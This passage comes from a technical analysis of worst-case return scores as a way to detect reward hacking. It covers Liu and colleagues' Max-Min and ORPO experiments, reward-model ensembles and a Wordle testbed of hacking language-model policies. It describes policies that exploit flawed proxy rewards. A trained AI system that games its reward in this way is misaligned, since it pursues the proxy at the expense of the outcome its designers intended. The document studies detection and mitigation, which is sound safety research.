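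Liu and colleagues also looked for the reward under which each policy scores lowest within a narrower linear family, the weighted sums of the true reward's features. These features are commute time, acceleration and headway, the distance to the car in front. For ORPO, the worst reward gives them weights of 0.63, 0.12 and 0.97, while the experimenters' true reward gives them 1, 1 and 0.1. ORPO's low score therefore comes from a reward that puts far more weight on headway than the true reward does, though this comparison is rough because weights depend on the features' units. A transport authority worried about tailgating might well put that much weight on headway, and the score would then be a useful warning.

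### The hacked policy in the pandemic simulator

In the pandemic simulator, the ORPO policy has a lower true return than the reference policy, so it meets the definition of reward hacking. Its worst-case return is also the lowest of the four. This is the strongest evidence in the comparison for using worst-case return to find bad policies.

Worst-case return didn't separate good policies from bad ones very sharply, however. ORPO*'s return of −4.46 million by this measure is almost as low as ORPO's −5.31 million, so someone who saw only those two numbers would have no reason to suspect that ORPO* improved on the reference policy and ORPO failed.

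The proxy in this simulator omits political cost, so the gap between a policy's unnormalized proxy and true returns is the political cost it incurs. The gap is 2.23 for ORPO and zero for ORPO* and Max-Min. Linear Max-Min has the largest gap, 3.97, but also the highest true return, because it does much better on the other terms. A policy can therefore exploit the omission and still do well overall, in which case it isn't hacking under the threshold definition.

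ORPO's failure here may also be unusual. The same researchers trained ORPO with nine other penalty strengths. All nine policies had higher true returns than the one in the table, though most still fell slightly short of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that ORPO beat its reference policy in this simulator. So the clearest success of worst-case scoring depends on one rather poor ORPO result.

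### How much of the difference comes from the worst-case objective

Max-Min differs from ORPO in its objective and in how thoroughly it trains the network for the occupancy ratio. ORPO* changes only the training, so we can separate the effects of the two differences.

ORPO* has a better worst-case return than ORPO in all four environments where both ran. Its true return is better in the pandemic and glucose simulators and worse in traffic and tomato watering. Max-Min shows the same pattern against ORPO, so better ratio estimates alone are enough to produce it.

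Max-Min looks better against ORPO*. Its true return is higher in traffic (12.70 against 10.26) and tomato watering (4.56 against 4.00), and about equal in the pandemic simulator and glucose. Its worst-case return is much better in all of these except tomato watering, where it is slightly worse. In these results, switching to the worst-case objective doesn't lower true return when both methods estimate the ratio with equal care.

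It isn't clear why better estimates lowered the true return in two environments, and Liu and colleagues leave the question open. One likely reason is that an undertrained network underestimates how far a policy departs from the reference and so penalizes the departure less. In traffic, that departure happened to be good under the true reward. The researchers also seem to have kept ORPO's other settings for ORPO*, although they had chosen those settings for the undertrained network. Searching for new settings might have raised ORPO*'s true return.

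### Nine policies from one training method

Liu and colleagues also trained Max-Min at nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the chatbot. The nine policies in each environment differ only in how much training relied on the proxy. They trained ORPO at the same nine values by converting each $r$ into a penalty strength.

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well two rankings of the same policies agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

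$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks. In traffic, the squared differences for Max-Min add up to 16, so $\rho = 1 - 96/720 = 0.87$. The coefficients in the next table were calculated for this report from the published returns.

| Environment | Max-Min: worst-case and true return | Max-Min: training $r$ and true return | ORPO: worst-case and true return | Max-Min policies above the reference |
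|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.87 | −0.22 | −0.20 | 2 of 9 |
| Pandemic | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 3 of 9 |
| Glucose | 0.97 | 0.93 | −0.27 | 3 of 9 |
| Tomato watering | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.37 | 5 of 9 |

For Max-Min, the two measures mostly agree. This matters because only 13 of the 36 policies had a higher true return than the reference policy (last column), so a designer who picked $r$ at random would probably have lowered the true return.

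Picking the policy with the best worst-case return would have avoided this in every environment. That policy has the highest true return of the nine in the pandemic simulator and the second highest in the other three environments. In traffic, for example, it is the $r = 0.3$ policy, with an unnormalized true return of −750, compared with −733 for the best of the nine, −1,004 for the reference policy and −1,428 for the worst. The designer can apply this rule without knowing the true reward.

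In tomato watering, the researchers didn't follow the rule, at least judging by these figures. They chose $r = 0.4$, which has the highest true return but only the seventh-best worst-case return. That policy spends the least time in unseen pairs, and it would have the best worst-case return if those pairs counted and their reward could be lower than about −300 standard deviations. Leaving this policy out raises the coefficient from 0.45 to 0.81, so it accounts for much of the weak agreement here.

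### Other explanations for the agreement

In these runs, each policy's worst-case return is calculated with the value of $r$ from its own training. If a policy's proxy return is positive, a higher $r$ improves its score without changing the policy. True return also tends to rise with $r$ in the pandemic and glucose simulators, so the two measures would agree to some extent even if the score contained no other information. In those simulators, $r$ alone predicts true return almost as well as the worst-case return does. In traffic and tomato watering, $r$ alone is a worse predictor than the worst-case return, so the score adds information about true return.

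Comparing policies is fairer when they are all scored at the same $r$, and Liu and colleagues did this for a few of them. In traffic, the scores of the three policies they rescored are in the same order as the true returns at all four values of $r$, though the scores change with $r$ much more than the formula allows.

In tomato watering, a better worst case does not always go with a better true return. When both are scored at $r = 0.4$, the policy trained at $r = 0.1$ has a worst-case return of −1.12, and the policy trained at $r = 0.4$ has −1.37. Their unnormalized true returns are 0.13 and 8.24, and the reference policy's is 5.96. The worst-case score therefore ranks a policy that waters almost nothing above the best policy available. At $r = 0.7$ and 0.9, it ranks the two correctly.

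Failed training could also explain much of the agreement. In traffic, Max-Min started from a copy of the reference policy, so a score of −38,000 shows that training went badly wrong, which probably lowered the true return as well. If so, worst-case return is useful for detecting failed training runs, but other measures, such as proxy return, might detect them too. The results for the nine values of $r$ don't include proxy return.

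The ORPO policies fit this account, because ORPO doesn't optimize the worst-case return and its coefficients are all fairly close to zero. In glucose there was plenty to predict, since ORPO's unnormalized true returns range from −94,400 to −50,900, but the coefficient is −0.27. In traffic, the two policies that fell below the reference policy have the best two worst-case returns. (The traffic coefficient and this comparison assume that two scores lost their minus signs in publication. They appear as 1,200 and 46,200, which is impossible for policies with proxy returns of a few standard deviations.)

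But these runs aren't a strong test of ORPO. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the nine values of $r$ correspond to a narrow range of penalty strengths. None of the resulting policies had a true return above 0.84 in tomato watering, whereas ORPO reached 9.10 in the main comparison.

### No policy scores above the reference

Every trained policy in the main comparison has a negative worst-case return over the general family, as do all 36 Max-Min policies from the nine values of $r$. The reference policy, which is the untrained starting point, has a worst-case return of 0, so it ranks first on this measure in all five environments. But it ranks last on true return in four of them and second to last in the pandemic simulator.

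A negative score means only that nobody can certify an improvement, and how much this matters depends on how negative the score is. Max-Min's −0.10 for the chatbot would still be a valuable guarantee, because it limits the loss to a tenth of a standard deviation. Its −268 in traffic allows losses far larger than a traffic authority would accept.

The chatbot figure is hard to believe. Under any reward with a standard deviation of 1, a policy can't gain more than the square root of its chi-squared divergence. The reported proxy and worst-case returns imply a limit of about 1, but the reported true return is 5.38. Either the figures are on different scales or the estimated divergence is much too low.

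Only Linear Max-Min has a positive worst-case return (0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator), and only over the linear family of rewards it trains against, which uses the proxy's features. If the true reward were in this family, both policies would be guaranteed improvements.

It isn't, because the true rewards include commute time and political cost, which the proxies lack. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the family from the true reward's features, the scores became negative:

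| Policy | Traffic, proxy features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO* | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Linear Max-Min loses its guarantee when the proxy leaves out something important, which is the situation the designer should worry about. Max-Min's scores hardly change in that situation, because it does not rely on the list of features. Even so, Linear Max-Min has the higher true return in both simulators, and in the pandemic simulator it keeps the better score under the true features.

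Because the linear family is narrower, its worst-case scores are also much closer to zero than the general ones, which makes them more plausible. In the pandemic simulator, they rank all four policies in the same order as true return does, with either set of features. In traffic, they still rank ORPO last, although it has the highest true return.

Calculating the worst-case reward can also help with diagnosis. In the pandemic simulator, the worst reward for Linear Max-Min under the true features gives political cost a weight of 0.97 and infections only 0.01. A designer who saw those weights would know to add political cost to the proxy. But the calculation can identify political cost only if it is already on the list of features.

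### Pessimistic ensembles of reward models

Researchers who train chatbots have tested a simpler kind of caution for several years. They train several reward models on the same preferences and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, introduced three ways to combine the scores, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes. One takes the mean. Another, called worst-case optimization, takes the lowest score any model gives the answer. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

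Suppose five models give an answer scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and −0.2. The mean is 0.80 and the minimum is −0.20, so the choice of rule decides whether training encourages an answer that one model dislikes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and deriving the caution from that distribution. One way to do this is to imagine an opponent who can shift the probabilities towards low rewards, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence from the original ones. The standard result is an effective reward of

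$$r_{\text{eff}} = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-R/\tau}\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the cost per unit of divergence. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, and a $\tau$ close to zero gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. In the example, the effective reward is 0.64 at $\tau = 1$ and −0.04 at $\tau = 0.1$. The three rules are therefore points on one scale of caution, and a designer can move between them by changing a single number.

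Taking the lowest score for each answer is stricter than taking the worst-case return over the five models. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. A policy that chooses each answer half the time averages 0.5 under either model, so its worst-case return is 0.5. The answer-by-answer rule scores both answers 0, so the same policy gets 0. This rule removes the benefit of hedging because it allows a different model to be right about each answer, the same independence assumption that makes rectangular families so pessimistic.

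The main weakness of all these rules is that the models may share their errors. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error of the mean of $n$ models has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 16%. Taking the minimum doesn't help much either, because if all five models overrate apologies, even the lowest score is too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that diversity matters, but using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors once a policy has optimized against them. Eisenstein and colleagues put a similar conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

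Liu and colleagues conclude from their chatbot test that ensembles alone are "insufficient to effectively mitigate reward hacking". Their ensemble had the lowest true return of the three trained policies and the highest proxy return (1.26, against 0.84 for Max-Min and 0.63 for ORPO). But they averaged the scores, the least cautious of the three rules, so the result is weak evidence about rules that use the lowest score.

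Newer work still uses the lowest score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives several estimates of the reward from trained policies, takes the lowest estimate for each answer, and defines its final policy as the one that maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* (2025) steers a language model toward up to ten objectives as it generates text, and reports better worst-case rewards and win rates than its baselines. The designer knows all of these objectives, so the results show that a method can raise the worst of several known rewards, but they don't test whether doing so raises a hidden one.

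Wang and colleagues did use a held-out reward in their chatbot experiment, where worst-case training did worse than ordinary training on the proxy. They argue that the worst-case objective can discard useful information in the proxy's ranking of answers. If the proxy ranks all the answers correctly and is wrong only about the size of the differences, the best policy is to always give the top answer. A policy that splits its probability between the top two answers then gets a lower return, because it guards against a ranking mistake that the proxy didn't make.

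Their result is evidence about training for the worst case, and doesn't directly show how well a policy's worst-case return predicts its true return.

### Guarantee or prediction

One could argue that the disagreements don't matter. A worst-case return is the least a policy will achieve across a family of rewards, and the experimenters' true reward is only one member of that family. ORPO's 16.91 in traffic could be luck, because the policy moved a long way from normal driving and the experimenters' reward happened to favour the result, which a reward with different weights on headway might not have done. Tests on many sampled rewards give this view some support, since Max-Min usually had the highest average there as well.

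The opposing view is that worst-case return can be too cautious to use. A designer who chose policies by worst-case return alone would keep the reference policy in all five environments, even though another policy has a better true return in each. The general family includes rewards that no designer would hold, and Linear Max-Min's score of −682,000 in the pandemic simulator must come from one of them. Linear Max-Min has the highest true return of the four policies there, and its score over the linear family with the true features is only −0.17.

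A policy with a positive score is certain to improve on the reference if the family is right, so the score's failure to predict the size of the improvement is not much of an objection. The defence is much weaker for negative scores. A score of −268 or −19,600 gives a traffic authority no useful guarantee. To prefer the policy with −268, the authority needs some reason to think that less negative scores predict better results. The pairs of policies from different methods give almost no support for this, but the nine Max-Min policies support it fairly well in three of the four environments.

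Even there, the score ranks policies but doesn't show which ones beat the reference policy on true return. In traffic, a Max-Min policy with a score of −314 beat it comfortably, while Max-Min policies with −85 in glucose and −1.33 in tomato watering fell short. Without the true reward, a designer couldn't have known what score was high enough in any of the three environments. Zero is the only threshold that the theory provides, and no trained policy reached it over the general family.

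## Estimating worst-case return from samples

The worst-case formula uses two numbers for each policy, its normalized proxy return $p$ and its sideways movement $s$, and researchers have to estimate both from a limited number of runs. An ordinary average of rewards gives $p$, but $s$ is much harder to estimate because it depends on the chi-squared divergence, and so on how often the reference policy visits each state-action pair that the trained policy visits. If the reference policy visits those pairs very rarely, a few thousand sampled steps contain almost no information about how often it does.

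### From trajectories to a score

In the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, Liu and colleagues estimate the score in these steps:

1. Run the reference policy and the trained policy, and record the state-action pairs and proxy rewards from each.
2. Use the reference policy's runs to estimate the proxy's mean and standard deviation. Normalize the trained policy's proxy rewards with them, and average the results to get $p$.
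3. Train a classifier to tell the two policies' pairs apart.
4. Exponentiate the classifier's output for each pair to get the occupancy ratio $L$.
5. Average $L - 1$ over the trained policy's pairs to get the chi-squared divergence.
6. Compute $s = \sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$ and put $p$ and $s$ into the formula $rp - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,s$.

For example, a proxy return of 0.8 and a divergence of 1.64 give $s = 1$, so the worst-case return at $r = 0.6$ is $0.48 - 0.80 = -0.32$.

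The classifier is a small neural network that outputs one number $d(s,a)$ for each pair. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1 + e^{d})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1 + e^{-d})\big]$$

The first term pushes outputs down on the reference policy's pairs, and the second pushes them up on the trained policy's pairs. Setting the derivative to zero for a single pair gives $e^d = \mu_\pi / \mu_{\text{ref}}$, the occupancy ratio. For a pair where the reference policy spends 20% of its time and the trained policy 60%, the best output is $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

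Laidlaw and colleagues took this technique from imitation learning, where Ho and Ermon used such a classifier to make a policy's occupancy measure match a demonstrator's. Imitation learning mainly requires finding which direction to change the policy, so a rough classifier may be good enough. Computing a worst-case score is much more demanding because it requires the average size of the ratio.

The estimates of $\chi^2$ and $p$ can also be inconsistent with each other, because they come from different calculations. The true divergence is never smaller than $p^2$, but the estimated divergence can be smaller than the square of the estimated $p$. The formula then contains the square root of a negative number, and the published algorithm has no step for handling this. In the glucose simulator, the Max-Min policy has a published $p$ of 102.66, so the formula fails if the policy's estimated divergence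 is below about 10,500.

Two environments don't need a classifier. Tomato watering has a finite number of pairs, so the researchers can count visits. A chatbot's network gives the exact probability of each answer, and Liu and colleagues estimate the divergence by averaging

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 2$$

over sampled answers, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two chatbots give the answer. The second fraction averages 1 as long as the trained chatbot can still give every answer that the reference can, so it doesn't change the expected result. It does keep every sampled value at or above zero. Exact probabilities still leave a sampling problem, because an answer's ratio is a product over its tokens. A ratio of 1.1 for each of 100 tokens multiplies to about 13,800, and eight sampled answers per prompt can easily miss the few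 answers that dominate the average. This may be why the chatbot's estimated divergence looked too small for its reported true return.

### What the error bound covers

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the classifier's error. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[|\hat L - L|\big] \le C\left(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the estimated ratio and $n$ is the smaller of the two sample sizes. The proof replaces the network's possible ratio functions with a finite set of $M$ functions, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from doing so. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

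The bound assumes that samples are independent, that the network can represent the true ratio, and that training finds the lowest loss on the sample. It also assumes that every ratio lies between two positive constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The upper limit rules out unseen pairs, and the lower limit rules out any policy that completely avoids something the reference policy does, as policies A and B do in the four-pair example. Liu and colleagues suggest clipping the ratio to enforce the limits. But if the true ratio is 10,000 and the upper limit is 100, the network can no longer represent it, and the estimated penalty will be too small.

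The constant $C$ is also very large for realistic ratios. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 100$, $\log(M/\delta) = 10$ and each sample has 40,000 pairs. Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, the published constants give an error bound of about 109,000, although the assumed limits prevent any ratio from being wrong by more than 100. Getting the bound below 1 would take more than $10^{24}$ samples. The theorem shows how the error shrinks with more data, but its bound is too loose to use as an error bar for a published score.

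### Rare pairs and the squared ratio

The bound is also weak because it averages the error over the reference policy's time, while the worst-case score depends on the squared ratio, which can be very large in pairs the reference policy almost never visits.

Suppose the reference policy visits a rare pair on one step in 10,000, and the trained policy visits it on one step in 100. The two policies are otherwise identical, and the rare pair has an average proxy reward, so $p = 0$. The ratio for this pair is 100, so it adds $100^2 \times 1/10{,}000 = 1$ to the mean of $L^2$. The chi-squared divergence is 0.98, and nearly all of it comes from this pair, which the trained policy visits 1% of the time. At $r = 0.6$, the worst-case return is −0.79.

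A sample of 10,000 independent steps from the reference policy contains the rare pair once on average, but the actual number varies. If we know the trained policy's share exactly and estimate the reference policy's by counting, we get these scores:

| Visits in the reference sample | Probability | Estimated ratio | Estimated worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | Infinite | No lower limit, or about 0 without the pair |
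| 1 | 37% | 100 | −0.79 |
| 2 | 18% | 50 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 6% | 33 | −0.45 |

The policy is the same in every row. Real samples are less informative than this, because successive steps of one run resemble each other.

The problem doesn't show up when researchers check whether the estimated ratio averages 1 under the reference policy, as the true ratio does. In the top row, the estimated ratio averages 0.99 over the reference sample.

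A classifier can fill gaps in the samples by learning from similar pairs, but exponentiating its output magnifies any error. The correct output for the rare pair is $\log 100$, or 4.6. If the classifier outputs half the correct value for every pair, the estimated ratio for the rare pair is 10, the divergence falls from 0.98 to 0.09, and the worst-case return rises to −0.23, even though the average error in the theorem is only about 0.014. If every output is 1.5 times the correct value, the ratio is 1,000 and the worst-case return is −2.5.

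### Undertrained classifiers

A network that outputs zero for every pair has a loss of $2\log 2$, or 1.39. It estimates a ratio of 1 everywhere, and so a divergence of zero. Liu and colleagues found that in the original ORPO code, the loss in the traffic simulator stayed at about 1.4 throughout training. They attribute this to the small number of network updates in each round.

The network must have been somewhat informative, since ORPO's penalty greatly changed true return in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. But undertraining probably still made the penalty too weak.

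Liu and colleagues trained the network much longer for ORPO*, Max-Min and Linear Max-Min. In the traffic simulator, they made 200 passes over each batch of 40,000 pairs, and the network's loss fell below 0.2. They stopped earlier in the glucose and pandemic simulators, where further training barely reduced the loss. Total training time rose from about 5 hours to 10 hours in traffic and from 7 hours to 37 hours in glucose.

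ORPO* spends less time than ORPO in unseen pairs, with a share of 0.018% against 0.038% in traffic and 0.003% against 0.025% in tomato watering. These differences are much larger than the reported variation, so they support the view that ORPO spent more time in unseen pairs because it was undertrained.

But a low training loss doesn't prove that the ratios are accurate. In a continuous environment, two sampled pairs are almost never identical, so a large enough network can memorize which batch each pair came from. It could separate two batches from the same policy and estimate large ratios where the true ratio is 1. Researchers could check for this by training the classifier on two batches from the reference policy, where the estimated divergence should be close to zero.

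### Unseen pairs in practice

Liu and colleagues describe two ways to leave unseen pairs out of the score. In their main text, they drop every trajectory that contains an unseen pair, while in their appendix they remove only the pairs themselves.

Whether to drop whole runs or only the steps in unseen pairs could matter a lot. If a run lasts 1,000 steps and 0.04% of steps, scattered at random, are in unseen pairs, about a third of runs contain at least one such step. Dropping those runs would also discard their steps in seen pairs, which may be unusual too if the policy behaves differently on the way to an unseen pair.

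Either way, the score omits the behaviour for which the worst case is unbounded, so a policy can score higher by straying further. In the rare-pair example, the trained policy scores −0.79 if the reference sample contains the pair once, but about 0 if the sample doesn't contain the pair, because the pair is then omitted as unseen.

In the continuous simulators, the researchers treat a pair as unseen when the classifier's output is infinite. Such a network normally outputs finite numbers, so the infinity probably appears when the computer exponentiates them. In the common 32-bit format, this happens when the output exceeds about 88.7. A pair with an output of 80 would count as seen, although its estimated ratio is about $10^{34}$. If this is how the test works, the boundary between seen and unseen depends on the computer's number format and has little to do with which pairs the reference policy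 visited.

Liu and colleagues found no unseen pairs in the pandemic and glucose simulators and report that the classifier's outputs stayed small there. They suggest that the network may have been undertrained or unable to recognize rare events. Small outputs are hard to reconcile with the pandemic scores. Under the formula, ORPO's worst-case return of −5.31 million implies a chi-squared divergence of about $5.5 \times 10^{13}$. This divergence is an average of $L - 1$ over sampled pairs, so at least one output must have been above 31.

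A batch of 3,860 pairs, the size used in that simulator, can show that the reference policy rarely visits something, but it is too small to show that the reference policy visits it trillions of times less often than the trained policy does. The network must have extrapolated the rest, so the difference between −4.46 million and −5.31 million is not very meaningful.

For tomato watering, the size of the correction for unseen pairs depends on the assumed lowest reward $R_{\min}$:

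| Policy | Score on visited pairs | Share of time in unseen pairs | Corrected score at $R_{\min} = -12$ | Corrected score at $R_{\min} = -1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −1.51 | 0.0250% | −1.51 | −1.76 |
| ORPO* | −1.09 | 0.0031% | −1.09 | −1.12 |
| Max-Min | −1.37 | 0.0010% | −1.37 | −1.38 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The true reward counts watered plants, so it can't fall below zero, which is about 12 standard deviations below the reference policy on the scale of the published true returns. The columns therefore use −12 as the lower limit. With that limit, the correction is at most 0.003, too small to change the results.

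The correction also treats similar pairs very differently. The formula can assign a reward of −800 to a pair that the reference policy visits once in a million steps, while a pair it never visits gets $R_{\min}$. If rewards cannot be below −12, that limit should apply to both pairs, but then the simple formula would no longer hold.

A pair is "unseen" if it is absent from 1,000 sampled runs of the reference policy. A second set of 1,000 runs of the same policy would probably include a few pairs that the first set missed, so even the reference policy could get a negative score. Publishing the share of pairs in the second set that are unseen would show how much of the figures above comes from limited sampling.

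### How much the reference data can show

*Off-policy evaluation* faces a closely related problem. It estimates a new policy's return from data that an older policy logged, by giving each logged run a weight $w$. The weight is the run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A standard measure of reliability is the *effective sample size*, which as a share of the logged data is approximately

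$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{1}{1 + \chi^2}$$

The weights average 1, and the mean of their squares is the chi-squared divergence plus one. So if the divergence is 99, then 10,000 logged runs are about as informative as 100 runs of the new policy.

Applying the same measure to state-action pairs roughly indicates how informative the reference data are about a trained policy. In traffic, the Max-Min policy's score of −268 implies a divergence of about 80,000, so a batch of 40,000 reference pairs is about as informative as half a pair from the trained policy. The figure for the Max-Min policy in the pandemic simulator is also about half a pair. If the scores are right, the data used to estimate them contain almost no examples of what the trained policy usually does.

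*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* examines this loss of coverage for policies that hack their reward. It uses a half-billion-parameter language model that plays Wordle with a list of 156 words. The list is short enough to calculate the exact probability of every guess, so any failure comes from poor coverage, not from a badly trained classifier.

The true score in this test rewards solving a game in fewer guesses, while the flawed proxies reward coloured letter clues. Seven attempts to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained models to imitate a scripted player that collected clues. The strongest of these solved more games than its starting model (64.5% versus 53.0%), but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it needed more guesses.

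For every confirmed hacking policy that the author evaluated from the logs, the effective sample size was 0.00 as a fraction of the logged data. Off-policy evaluation therefore could not produce reliable estimates for these policies, where they mattered most. For a harmless variant that stayed close to the logged policy, the estimate was 0.397, and direct runs gave between 0.385 and 0.401.

A low effective sample size didn't identify hacking, though, because the best genuinely improved policy had one of 0.03, also too low for a reliable estimate. The author then compared hacking with harmless change when the weights had similar variance, and none of six diagnostics passed a preset test for being specific to hacking. Like a large sideways movement, a low effective sample size shows that a policy has changed but not whether the change is bad.

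The share of a policy's guesses to which the logged policy gave only its minimum probability looked more promising as a measure. It was 15–16% for the hacking policies, 12% for a policy that was simply bad, and at most 5% for harmless ones. This measure resembles the share of time a policy spends in unseen pairs, which is some reason to report time in unseen pairs alongside a worst-case score. But the study used one random seed and a very small model, and it didn't include a hacking policy that stays within familiar behaviour.

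The same post describes work by Thomas and colleagues that gives a lower confidence bound on a policy's return instead of a single estimate. A similar bound would be useful for worst-case scores. A positive score guarantees that a policy improves on the reference policy when the score is computed with the true $p$ and $s$, but underestimating $s$ can turn a negative score into a positive one.

### Checking published scores against the formula

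A policy's $p$ and $s$ don't depend on $r$, so its scores at two values of $r$ determine both, and the formula then predicts its score at any other value. Liu and colleagues scored several Max-Min policies at four values of $r$, which lets us check their figures against the formula.

For each of the four tomato-watering policies, a single choice of $p$ and $s$ reproduces all four scores to within about 0.06. For the policy trained at $r = 0.4$, the best fit is roughly $p = 0.80$ and $s = 1.78$.

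In traffic, they don't. The table shows the published scores of the policy trained at $r = 0.3$, and the other columns are calculated. One uses $p$ and $s$ derived from the first two scores. Another uses the published proxy return of 3.63 as $p$, with $s$ derived from the score at $r = 0.3$. The last column shows the $s$ that each score would require if $p$ were 3.63.

| $r$ | Published score | Predicted from the first two scores | Predicted from $p = 3.63$ and the score at $r = 0.3$ | Required $s$ if $p = 3.63$ |
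|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2,794.63 | −2,794.63 | −281 | 2,809 |
| 0.3 | −268.31 | −268.31 | −268.31 | 282 |
| 0.5 | −82.07 | +2,445 | −243 | 97 |
| 0.9 | −22.03 | +8,889 | −120 | 58 |

The required $s$ should be the same in every row, but it varies by a factor of nearly 50. No other value of $p$ makes $s$ constant, because the first two scores determine both $p$ and $s$, and the resulting prediction for $r = 0.5$ has the wrong sign. The two other traffic policies fail the same test.

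Variation between runs is an unlikely cause, since the reported uncertainty is between 1.5% and 4% of each score. Dropped trajectories can't explain it either, because this policy spent no time in pairs that the classifier marked as unseen. The cause may be that the researchers trained a new classifier for each value of $r$. An increase of 4.6 in its outputs for the pairs that dominate the average could raise $s$ from 282 to 2,809. This is conjecture, but it would fit the contrast with tomato watering, where counting replaces the classifier.

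The formula also supports the earlier assumption that two ORPO scores in traffic were published without their minus signs. A worst-case return can't exceed $rp$, so scores of +1,200 at $r = 0.1$ and +46,200 at $r = 0.2$ would require normalized proxy returns $p$ of at least 12,000 and 231,000. The other seven ORPO scores in that table are all negative, between about −1,800 and −87,000.

The tomato scores fit the formula, but the fit is inconsistent with the published proxy return for the policy trained at $r = 0.4$. The fitted proxy return is 0.80, while the reported normalized value is 4.68. The fit implies a divergence of about 3.8, but a proxy return of 4.68 would require a divergence of at least 21.9.

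The reported worst-case and true returns may be on different scales. The reported returns imply a standard deviation for the proxy of 0.4 in tomato watering, 0.8 in the pandemic simulator and 20 in traffic. When Liu and colleagues converted values of $r$ into ORPO's penalty strengths, they used standard deviations of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.0002. Some figures may be totals over a run and others averages per step. If so, each measure would still rank the policies in the same order, but a worst-case return of −1.37 and a true return of 4.56 for the same policy wouldn't be in the same units.

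## Comparing scores across environments

Liu and colleagues' Max-Min policies have worst-case returns of −268.31 in the traffic simulator and −0.10 in the chatbot environment. Both scores are normalized, which makes some comparisons between environments valid, but the size of a score also depends on the environment and on how researchers tested the policy. The gap between these two scores therefore doesn't show that the method did far worse in traffic, and their average would be hard to interpret.

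### What normalization makes equal

The reference policy has a normalized score of zero in every environment, so the sign of a score shows whether a policy's return was better or worse than the reference policy's, in both traffic and chatbot training.

The unit is also the same in one sense, since it is always one standard deviation of reward under the reference policy. A policy's score therefore doesn't depend on arbitrary choices of measurement, such as whether the designer records delay in seconds or hours.

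But the size of a standard deviation differs between environments. Suppose that under ordinary driving, delay has a standard deviation of 1 minute in one town and 10 minutes in another. A policy that saves drivers an average of 5 minutes in both towns scores 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Normalized scores therefore tend to be larger where the reference policy's rewards vary little.

### What still differs

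The correlation level $r$ and the amount of sampling both differ between environments in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

| Environment | $r$ | Sample used for scoring | Max-Min, worst case | ORPO, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 200 runs | −268.31 | −19,600 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 20 runs | −63.29 | −5,310,000 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 200 runs | −1.71 | −27.54 |
| Tomato watering | 0.4 | 1,000 runs | −1.37 | −1.51 |
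| Chatbot | 0.4 | 8 answers per prompt | −0.10 | −1.84 |

The value of $r$ can have a very large effect on the score. Glucose seems to be one of Max-Min's better results, but its score of −1.71 assumes an excellent proxy, with $r = 0.9$. If we recalculate from the published proxy and worst-case returns at $r = 0.4$, the value used for the chatbot, Max-Min's score falls to about −157 and ORPO's falls from −27.54 to about −208. ORPO's score is 16 times as far below zero as Max-Min's at $r = 0.9$, but only 1.3 times as far at $r = 0.4$.

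Scores also depend on how much of the trained policy's behaviour the reference policy already covers. Suppose a trained policy spends 10% of its time on a manoeuvre with an average proxy reward and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. At $r = 0.6$, its worst-case return is −0.18 if the reference policy spends 5% of its time on the manoeuvre, and −2.51 if the reference policy spends 0.1%.

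This may partly explain the mild scores in tomato watering, where the reference policy takes 10% of its actions at random. If there were five actions, each would have a probability of at least 2% in every state. The traffic reference policy imitates a model of human driving and has no such built-in randomness.

The number of state-action pairs affects the range of possible scores. If the reference policy spends a share $q$ of its time in some pair, a normalized reward there can't be lower than

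$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

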